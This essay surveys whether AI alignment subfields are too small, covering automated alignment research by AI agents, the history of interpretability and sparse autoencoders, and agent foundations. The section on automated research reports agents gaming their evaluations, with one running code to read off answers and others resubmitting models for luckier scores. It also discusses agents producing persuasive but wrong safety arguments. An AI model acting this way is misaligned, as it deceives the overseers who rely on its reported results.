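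That is unlikely, because MATS is more prestigious than most programmes and some people complete more than one fellowship. Employers are also short of senior researchers, so they want recruits who need little supervision. The field may therefore have too few mentors for its many beginners. If so, funding ten experienced research managers would do more than funding ten new graduates. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists some recent programmes for experienced people, including a paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders.

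### AI agents as researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe alignment as "bottlenecked by human researchers", with more promising directions than people to pursue them. They tested whether AI agents could help with one such problem. A weak model labels some examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The aim is for the student to do better than its teacher, as an AI system more capable than people would have to do if people supervised it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

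PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the student's score when it learns from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a "performance gap recovered" (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked for 800 agent-hours over five days and reached 0.97. The agents' run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

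The agents' best method scored lower on other tasks, with 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, though the code score was still twice the human result. When the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concludes that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

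A later experiment covered ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs). Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of these faults. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and did so on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

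The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or improve it, while the agents received scores for about 150 methods per fault. The best of 150 noisy scores will also be partly luck. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, and the average human proposal closed 20 per cent. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Anthropic also sells the agents, so it has an interest in the result.

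Even so, the agents did in days work that would have taken a small team much longer. On problems with a reliable score, AI agents already give the field more research capacity than its human researchers alone provide.

### Do agents benefit from company?

An experimenter can control which AI agents see each other's results, which is almost impossible with human researchers. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where five agents posted their findings, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the sycophancy gap, down from 23.3 per cent with the forum. This looks like a knowledge spillover between agents, but the evidence is weak because each condition ran only once.

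Copies of one model also tend to produce similar ideas. In the earlier experiment, agents that started from the same instructions soon settled on a few ideas. They made much less progress than agents with different starting points, although they still scored almost three times as high as the two people. In the later experiment, 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. Starting five agents from different human ideas did not help there, perhaps because the standard technique was already good.

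A thousand similar agents are therefore worth much less than a thousand independent colleagues when the task is to judge something. If n judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.2, nine agents are worth about three and a half independent judges, and a thousand are worth five. Adding more copies can never raise the number above five.

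Human researchers who use AI may also become more alike in what they study. Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6 per cent with AI use. Ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner, which would explain part of the difference in output. Much of the data predates AI agents. The narrowing is small, but it would matter more in a field that has not yet worked out which questions to ask.

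### Colleagues to replace or answers to check

One view is that AI agents can replace the colleagues a small field lacks. A group of five could use them to search the literature, write code, run experiments and suggest techniques from subjects none of them knows. Anthropic suggests that many ideas that take little effort to generate might compensate for poor "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 30 runs that began with a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

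The other view is that agents increase the need for people who choose questions and check answers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal when agents created benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, because their agents worked on raising scores on benchmarks that people had already chosen, which is a different job from deciding what to measure.

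In software development, AI can increase activity far more than finished output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent, so most of the extra code had apparently not yet become a product.

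The same limit would apply to research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 70 on experiments and 30 on choosing the question and judging the results. If agents do the experiments ten times faster, the project takes 37 hours, and a field of 600 people can finish as many projects as 1,620 could before. If the experiments took no time, they could finish as many as 2,000 could before. To get beyond that, people would have to choose questions and judge results faster, or leave more of that work to the agents.

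Mathematicians can leave much of the checking to machines. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard problem in logic takes exponential time to solve. The proof came with a software-verified version, and Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that outside researchers also re-proved a faster way of multiplying matrices that OpenAI published that month.

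People still had plenty of work to do after AI produced OpenAI's proof that a quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions. Five outside experts examined the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the result but said the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on. Physics and mathematics could easily supply five independent experts, but some branches of alignment barely have five full-time researchers.

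Alignment also has fewer answers that software can verify. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. Nobody can safely release such a system to see whether it causes a disaster, so researchers must rely on indirect tests and judge how much these reveal. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. The agents also share blind spots, so agreement between their studies is less reassuring.

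The experiments support part of this argument. In Wen and colleagues' study, one agent was supposed to predict whether a piece of code was correct, but it ran the code and read off the answer. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. The researchers caught these cases, but in both studies they knew what a correct result looked like. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with questions on which human judgement is unreliable, and experiments with a clear score can't show how agents would do on those questions.

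Agents might even leave alignment research further behind capabilities research. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies warned that the leading firms believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's understanding of them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers who make models more capable can usually measure their success directly. Agents may therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, so alignment research could grow and still become smaller relative to its task.

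A funder who can pay ten salaries now has less reason to hire people to improve scores on existing benchmarks, since an AI agent does that for a few dollars an hour. People who can turn a vague worry into a test that agents cannot cheat are harder to replace, as are people with enough independent judgement to reject a persuasive safety argument. A field that relies on agents needs several people with that judgement who do not all use the same model.

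## Has interpretability passed its minimum viable size?

The 2025 staff list includes about 120 full-time equivalents at organisations listed under interpretability. In 2019, mechanistic interpretability, the branch that analyses networks piece by piece, had only a handful of researchers. Its history is short and mostly public, so we can check whether people, tools, meetings or results came first.

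### Six authors and a new name

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer into one new number, called its activation. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between neurons, and nobody decides in advance what a neuron will respond to. In 2019 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata were studying InceptionV1, a network that recognises images. With four co-authors, they published *Zoom In*, the first of OpenAI's Circuits articles, in March 2020. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that performs a recognisable step, such as combining simple curves into a more complex shape.

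In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explain that Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from the usual method at the time of highlighting the pixels that most influenced a network's answer. Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and turned from images to language. In 2021 they published a mathematical framework for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2022 they described induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B A B A, an induction head finds an earlier A and predicts B, which followed it.

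*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) lists eleven milestones in mechanistic interpretability, all from 2020 to 2023. The first workshop devoted to the subject took place in 2024, so the field could produce important results without conferences of its own. The lack of later milestones doesn't show that progress stopped, since a survey written in 2025 will favour papers that have had time to become influential.

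Olah's circle had advantages that most groups of six lack. Companies paid their salaries, much as the Medical Research Council had paid for Brenner's worm research. They also had a neighbouring field in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. NLP researchers had been examining the insides of language models since 2016. They started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018 and produced some of the eleven milestones.

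### How a sparse autoencoder works

The Circuits researchers soon found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts to represent. The network can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

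A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The first neuron is now involved in all three concepts and the second in two, so neither has a clear meaning. We can still recover the concepts by multiplying the layer's activations by each direction, adding up the products, and replacing negative totals with zero. If only A is present, the scores for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right concepts appear at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and every score is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once, which is what "sparse" means here.

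In a real model nobody knows the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns them from examples. It turns the layer's activations x into a longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets W, V, b and c. In its basic form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

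The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it stands for, or use a language model to generate the guess.

Anthropic (2023) made the case for sparse autoencoders using a small language model. Seven months later, Freeman, Sumers and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Strengthening a feature changed the model's behaviour in the way the feature's label suggested.

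Training an autoencoder is expensive for an outsider because it requires running the model on a huge amount of text and recording its activations. Using a finished one costs little. Neuronpedia, a public website, has a page for every feature of many released autoencoders. One of these autoencoders, for a small Google model, has 16,384 features. A visitor can see which texts activate a feature, read a language model's explanation of it, and form a hypothesis without training anything. As in the section on tools, even a single user gains because somebody else has paid the fixed cost.

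### Tools, meetings and companies

Other shared tools made interpretability research easier still. TransformerLens lets researchers read and change the activations inside open models while they run. SAELens is software for training and loading sparse autoencoders. Gemma Scope is a collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models and released for free.

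| Year | Results | Tools | Meetings and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | – | First BlackboxNLP workshop |
| 2020 | First Circuits articles | – | – |
| 2021–22 | Transformer framework, induction heads | TransformerLens | – |
| 2023 | Sparse autoencoders on a small language model | Neuronpedia | – |
| 2024 | Up to 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet | SAELens, Gemma Scope | First dedicated workshop, at ICML; first New England workshop; Goodfire |
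| 2025 | Simpler methods match or beat autoencoders | – | Second dedicated workshop, at NeurIPS; second New England workshop |
| 2026 | Evidence that single neurons are mostly understandable | Ready-made "lenses" for 36 models | Third dedicated workshop, at ICML |

The field produced results first, then software, then meetings. The software clearly changed who could take part. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, trained its own autoencoder on Meta's Llama-3-8B, and Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* describes the company's work on models of DNA. But it is hard to say how much of the field's growth the software caused, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, just as these tools were becoming available, and made far more people want to know how language models work.

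Estimates of the field's size vary enormously. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 3 publications on "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. They warn that this count leaves out blogs and forums, where much of the work appeared, and papers that don't use the term. For *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 13,000 studies on how AI models work inside, presumably including many that Olah's circle would not have counted. Over 600 people attended the 2025 NeurIPS workshop, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno). That is a hundred times the number who wrote *Zoom In*, but many people who attend a workshop work mainly on other subjects.

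### Signs of a working field

A field that can sustain itself should have shared tools, regular venues, connected authors and results that other people can reproduce. Interpretability has plenty of tools, and volunteers help maintain them. Neuronpedia, for example, reports a surge of outside contributions to SAELens. The field also has enough venues. Besides the three dedicated workshops, BlackboxNLP is still running and had 28 full papers in 2025. NEMI's *Accepted Work* (2025) lists enough research to fill two poster sessions at a regional meeting in Boston.

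Nobody appears to have published a co-authorship network of interpretability, so the test described in the section on connected authors has not been done. The nearest study, *From Insights to Actions* (2024), examines how interpretability papers have influenced the rest of NLP, not who wrote them together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) provides some indirect evidence, since its 29 authors from 19 institutions form 406 linked pairs. A network built from such papers would probably have a giant component, though it might depend heavily on a few of them.

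For years, however, interpretability researchers were split into two communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how mechanistic researchers began studying language models without engaging the NLP researchers already doing so, and often reinvented their methods. By 2019, NLP researchers had discovered that a badly designed test could seem to find more information in random word representations than in trained ones. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem with newer methods. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon, in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion. If the two communities had read each other's work, comparison with a random network might have become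 routine much sooner.

Attempts to reproduce results have also had mixed success. Andy Xu, a Neuronpedia contributor, trained a small version of a recent method that puts a model's internal states into words. It worked for simple concepts, but Neuronpedia's team could not reproduce more complex findings, such as how a model plans a poem, possibly because the small model doesn't plan. Such attempts cost little because the models and software are free. Wang and colleagues had AI agents repeat the experiments in 16 papers, which the agents did more reliably than a general coding agent.

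Judging by these signs, interpretability has very probably passed its minimum viable size, but what that size was remains unknown. Six people produced results when a company paid them, and several hundred now sustain tools and workshops. The minimum for surviving without a rich funder could be anywhere between those two sizes. Nobody has tested whether the field could survive without the AI companies, which still employ many of its leading researchers.

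### What did more researchers achieve?

By January 2025, the field had grown for five years, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reported that it still had no satisfactory definition of a feature, its basic concept. The review describes sparse autoencoders and their relatives as the most popular way to break a network into parts, but lists their faults. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training text. One trained on ordinary text may have no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while one trained on conversations does.

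In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of autoencoders for detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that had not appeared in training. They compared them with a linear probe, a far simpler method that fits one weighted sum of all the activations to labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. One that used about twenty features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap with the probe.

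The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in it. They did not call the method useless, since it had helped them find flaws in their own data. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) at MIT found that simpler methods could find such flaws too.

Having more people in the field did help expose the problem. Smith and colleagues write that their own result would not have been enough to make them change course. They changed course because other teams had found similar failures when using autoencoders to detect concepts, remove knowledge or steer a model. Bad luck or a poorly chosen task may explain one disappointing experiment, but is unlikely to explain four by separate teams. A field of five people could not have run all four within a few months. Gemma Scope also helped by letting outsiders test autoencoders that a well-funded team had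 trained, which made it hard to blame the failures on poor training.

It is less clear that having more researchers helped anyone find a better idea. In May 2024, the post *EIS XIII* complained that Anthropic had yet to show that autoencoders were more useful than simpler methods. The large teams took almost a year to reach a similar view.

### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups returned to neurons as the unit of analysis, which most of the field had abandoned. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. If so, researchers can trace circuits through the network itself, without a second network to interpret it.

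In October Cammarata, now at Goodfire, went further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the founding evidence for superposition "was misread". *Zoom In* had shown a single circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover the car. Cammarata reports that no later neuron recovers it, and knows of no second published example. InceptionV1's last layer had confusing neurons because the network's design trained its deep layers badly. With a better design but the same size and data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to understand.

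Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. If the two sides were independent, about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job on each side, and those two jobs could still be different. The estimates also depend on a judgement about what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as reasonable growth from one job, but a stricter judge might count two.

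Two papers from November avoid some of this judgement by measuring effects. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the specialised parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what activates it. For example, one neuron responds to questions whose answers are "John the Ripper", a password-cracking tool, and "John", the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. This supports Cammarata's figure but doesn't confirm it, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

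Goodfire sells interpretability, so it benefits if people believe that networks are easy to understand. But it had built its early work on autoencoders, and Anthropic had argued in 2023 that the neuron was the wrong unit of analysis. Both organisations were publishing evidence against their own earlier positions, which makes that evidence more credible.

Outsiders began to check these results within weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models and counted the neurons each needs for every word or part of a word.

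| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million parameters) | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| Largest (27 billion parameters) | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

Large models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, a person cannot follow 286,000 of them at every step. The test concerns how many neurons matter, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of whether 90 per cent have one main function. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, it is also unknown whether the findings hold for the leading companies' own models, whose designs are secret.

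### Had the field followed one assumption too closely?

There is a good defence of the earlier work. In 2023 the evidence against neurons looked strong. Anthropic's reviewer gave the median neuron in its small model a score of 0 out of 14, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Those models were older or smaller than the ones studied now, and the automatic descriptions were much worse. The new studies rely on AI agents that can examine thousands of neurons and test their own explanations, which was impossible in 2020. Autoencoder features also gave later researchers a standard of comparison, which Arora and colleagues used to judge how sparse neurons are.

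Neurons have also failed some of the tests that autoencoders failed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team moved away from autoencoders after a very similar comparison. Neurons do have the advantage of needing no training or labels. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, and facts are still spread over many neurons, so the idea of superposition may turn out to be exaggerated but not wrong.

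Even so, the field probably did lean too heavily on one assumption. Believing in superposition was reasonable in 2023, but researchers should not have left the example that introduced it unchecked for six years. There were also early hints that network design mattered. In 2022, changing the formula that neurons apply raised the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret from 35 to 60 per cent, though possibly by hiding other concepts. A few researchers kept studying neurons throughout, and Tigges and colleagues cite work from 2021, 2022 and 2024. But most of the field shared the same early evidence and popular tools, much like the fully connected groups in Zollman's model. Gemma Scope probably strengthened this habit, because its hundreds of free autoencoders made another autoencoder study the easiest project for a newcomer.

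Nobody can say whether a smaller field would have noticed the problem sooner. Cammarata, who was there at the start, overturned the original example after many months of work with better tools, and did not need a large community to do it. Newer researchers also contributed. Arora and colleagues had reached part of the same conclusion earlier from outside the original group, and Shone did her work in a fellowship programme. A field that had stayed at six people would have had fewer chances of a second opinion.

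Ten more salaries would increase the 120 FTEs by about 8 per cent. If all ten went to people who study neurons because they are now in fashion, the field could repeat its mistake with a different unit of analysis. The money would probably do more good if some of it paid for checks that the companies have little reason to run, such as having people outside Goodfire label a random sample of neurons without knowing which answer would support the theory.

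## Is agent foundations too small to make progress?

While interpretability grew from a handful of people to several hundred, agent foundations stayed tiny, with fewer than ten full-time equivalents on the 2025 staff list. Its researchers want to know what an agent is and what it takes for a system to have beliefs and goals, to reason about itself, and to keep its goals when it rewrites its own program. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the work as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. The field studies something real by almost purely mathematical methods, and researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to use.

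### Betting on the digits of π

The best-known result in agent foundations concerns beliefs about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory cannot describe a reasoner who has not yet worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and under the laws of probability, a reasoner must be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from. A reasoner who obeys these laws and is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit without calculating it. Logicians have known about this problem since at least 1950.

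*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a partial solution based on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the price of the share is the reasoner's probability. Suppose shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" always cost 30 cents when n is large. A trader who sold one share for each of these digits would take in 30 cents a share and pay out 10 cents on average, because about one digit in ten is a 7. The profit would be about $200 on a thousand digits, and it would grow without limit as the trader sold more shares.

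A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices never let a trader make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, provided the trader works out its strategy reasonably fast (in polynomial time). Its price for a bet on a distant digit must therefore settle at about 10 cents, long before anyone has calculated that digit.

The paper also gives an algorithm that meets this condition:

1. It combines all the fast traders into one, limiting how much each can lose. If any of them could make unlimited profits, so could the combined trader.
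2. Each day it looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. If the trader would buy a share, the price should be higher, and if the trader would sell, it should be lower. A theorem from topology guarantees that suitable prices exist.
3. The algorithm finds these prices only approximately, so the trader can still gain up to 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. But these gains add up to less than $1, however long the market runs.

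Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power, and most of its guarantees apply to the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is.

Three other lines of work are central to the field:

- **Embedded agency,** which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant set out in 2018, deals with agents that are part of the world they act on. Unlike a player looking down at a chessboard, such an agent cannot hold a complete model of its surroundings, which include itself.
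- **Finite factored sets,** which Garrabrant published alone in 2021, offer a way to infer which events came first from the probabilities of different outcomes.
- **Infra-Bayesianism,** which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began in 2020, is a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all leave something out. The agent works with partial descriptions of the world and chooses the action with the best worst case.

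Garrabrant worked on three of the four subjects, so the founding texts have only eight authors in total. More recent work comes from equally small groups. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists two theories of what makes a concept natural, one by John Wentworth and David Lorell and the other by Sam Eisenstat. A result in this field doesn't need a large team, although author counts leave out colleagues who commented on drafts.

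### The main employer changes course

*Logical Induction* has five authors, all of whom worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. MIRI was the centre of the field for a decade, but agent foundations was its main activity for only about four years, according to the history it published when it changed strategy.

| Period | MIRI's main activity |
|---|---|
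| 2000 to about 2003 | Trying to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people |
| About 2003 | Turning to the alignment problem |
| About 2006–12 | Building communities concerned with reasoning and existential risk |
| 2013–16 | Agent foundations, and helping the wider alignment field to start |
| 2017–20 | A new research programme with more engineering |
| 2021–22 | Looking for a better plan, with some support for agent foundations |
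| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that its senior figures, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results in time. Its leaders had considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as a separately funded group. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski reports that much of his research time in the first half of the year was lost to discussions about the team's future and then to job and grant applications.

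Since then, several small groups have worked in the field. Altair's group, Dovetail, averaged about two full-time equivalents in 2024, according to Altair's comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. The 2025 review puts Kosoy's programme at three. It also estimates the staff of seven other theoretical programmes, but mostly as "1–10", so the total for all eight could be from 14 to 73. Some people appear under more than one programme, and several of the programmes are not agent foundations in the narrow sense. Dellago has also announced AIXI Labs, an organisation named after a mathematical model of an ideal agent.

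Meetings have grown faster than permanent posts. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, held its first conference in 2024. The second, in 2025, had more than 100 participants and published proceedings, according to Longterm Wiki. Iliad planned for 150 to 200 participants at the third, in Berkeley in August 2026. These conferences also cover other theoretical approaches to alignment, so the specialised meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026 is a better guide to the size of the field. It had about 35 places, according to Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*. Iliad also ran an intensive course in London in April 2026, and Gietelink Oldenziel reports plans for three new groups of fellows before the end of the year.

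The largest new source of money for alignment theory is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. In February 2026 the UK government announced that £27 million would be available and that the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries. The institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* reproduces the institute's list of priorities, which includes theoretical subjects such as cryptography, computational complexity, game theory and learning theory but does not name agent foundations. The institute expected to reopen applications in summer 2026.

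Some agent foundations researchers can fit their work under these headings. The 2025 review lists the institute among the funders of Kosoy's programme, which draws on learning theory. But money for individual research positions can be hard to find. Kosoy sought money to hire a third researcher through an appeal on the funding website Manifund, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, but raised nothing there.

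### Why has progress been slow?

Whether progress has been slow depends on the standard. Five people partly solved a problem that logicians had recognised more than sixty years earlier, which is respectable by the standards of mathematics. MIRI instead judges the field against a deadline, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas). When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was nine years.

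Altair hopes that with as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology had, the field could reach a similarly deep understanding of agents. If a shortage of people is the main obstacle, Iliad's courses and fellowships should produce noticeably more good results within a few years. AI tools will also raise output over that period, so a fair test would compare agent foundations with other small areas of mathematics that have the same tools but no new recruits. But Altair doesn't think recruitment should come first, and writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that one more person would do more good by working to slow AI down.

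Soares and Yudkowsky think technical alignment is too hard to attempt at humanity's current level of intelligence, and that people should first find ways to enhance human thinking. If they are right, new researchers would add partial results without bringing a solution much closer, though those results should still fit together.

A more damaging possibility is that the questions are badly posed. A commenter on Altair's essay, who does not work in AI safety, argues that computation may be unusual in having such a neat mathematical definition, and that people remember the ideas mathematicians formalised and forget the many they failed to formalise. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves say it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory account of uncertainty about mathematics.

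The history of computation suggests a way to tell a hard question from a bad one. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computation in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent. If agency is an equally definite concept, groups that start from different ideas should eventually arrive at equivalent definitions of it. The two theories of natural concepts would be a good place to test this. A proof that they pick out the same concepts would be encouraging. If researchers instead kept producing new frameworks with no connection to the old ones, that would suggest the field is asking the wrong questions.

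The same commenter also blames the lack of experiments, arguing that researchers can study people and cheaply run experiments on AI models, so a theory of agency that doesn't cover either is unlikely to be right about more powerful systems. Altair had already argued that current models do not show the behaviour in question, and that Turing did not need experiments to work out what computers could do. Another commenter gives more examples of ideas that came from reasoning, including Einstein's thought experiments. The critic replies that experiments later showed which of these ideas to keep.

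Altair's position has become harder to defend now that some AI agents can pursue a research goal for days. Researchers could test the critic's explanation by deriving a prediction about such agents from each framework. If experiments quickly eliminated some frameworks, a lack of experiments had been holding the field back. If nobody could derive any predictions, the definitions would be the more likely problem. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind discussed the related problem of how theorists could make their work more useful to experimenters.

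The Alignment Project reflects another view that alignment has lacked specialists from established disciplines. If so, outsiders should solve some old problems quickly with techniques that agent foundations researchers did not know, as a Soviet visitor did for Persi Diaconis. Links with universities are already growing. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, has written with Cole Wyeth on what goes wrong when such an agent is part of its own world, and the philosopher Sven Neth has examined whether an AI system would let people switch it off. But the field was never completely isolated. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented logical induction at an academic conference on rationality and knowledge.

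MIRI closed the team partly because progress seemed slow, so losing MIRI cannot explain why it seemed slow before 2024. MIRI had also been scaling back its alignment research since late 2020 (MIRI 2024). The loss may still have slowed the field since then, as Demski's lost months suggest. Research has continued, though, and the 2025 review lists new work by Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat. One commenter on MIRI's announcement had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team concluded that an independent organisation would be healthier than an employer that had no hope for the work. MIRI praised the team's past work in the announcement. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, calls the team a "slam dunk at the time" and says that many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency.

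These explanations could all be true, and the evidence does not yet single one out. All of them are consistent with the field being small, because hard or badly posed questions also discourage recruits and funders.

### Finding, checking or building?

The shortage of people in agent foundations seems smallest among those who find results. The field's eight founding authors produced four substantial lines of work, and newer researchers regularly propose their own frameworks.

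Any patient mathematician can check the proofs in *Logical Induction*, although the paper is more than 120 pages long. It is much harder to judge whether a definition captures what matters about agents. That takes someone who understands the aim but has no stake in the answer, and there are few such people. The 2025 review lists David Matolcsi as the only critic of each of two separate theoretical programmes, Kosoy's and one on explaining the behaviour of neural networks. The review also lists a 2025 post by Max Harms on serious flaws in Harms's own proposal for AI systems that accept correction. Harms deserves credit for publishing the flaws, but a field should not have to rely on researchers to do this for their own work.

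People build on the results, but slowly. Eight years after *Logical Induction*, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) called it the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about mathematics and used markets to handle statements that nobody can ever prove or disprove. Wyeth and Hutter's paper also continues the work on embedded agency.

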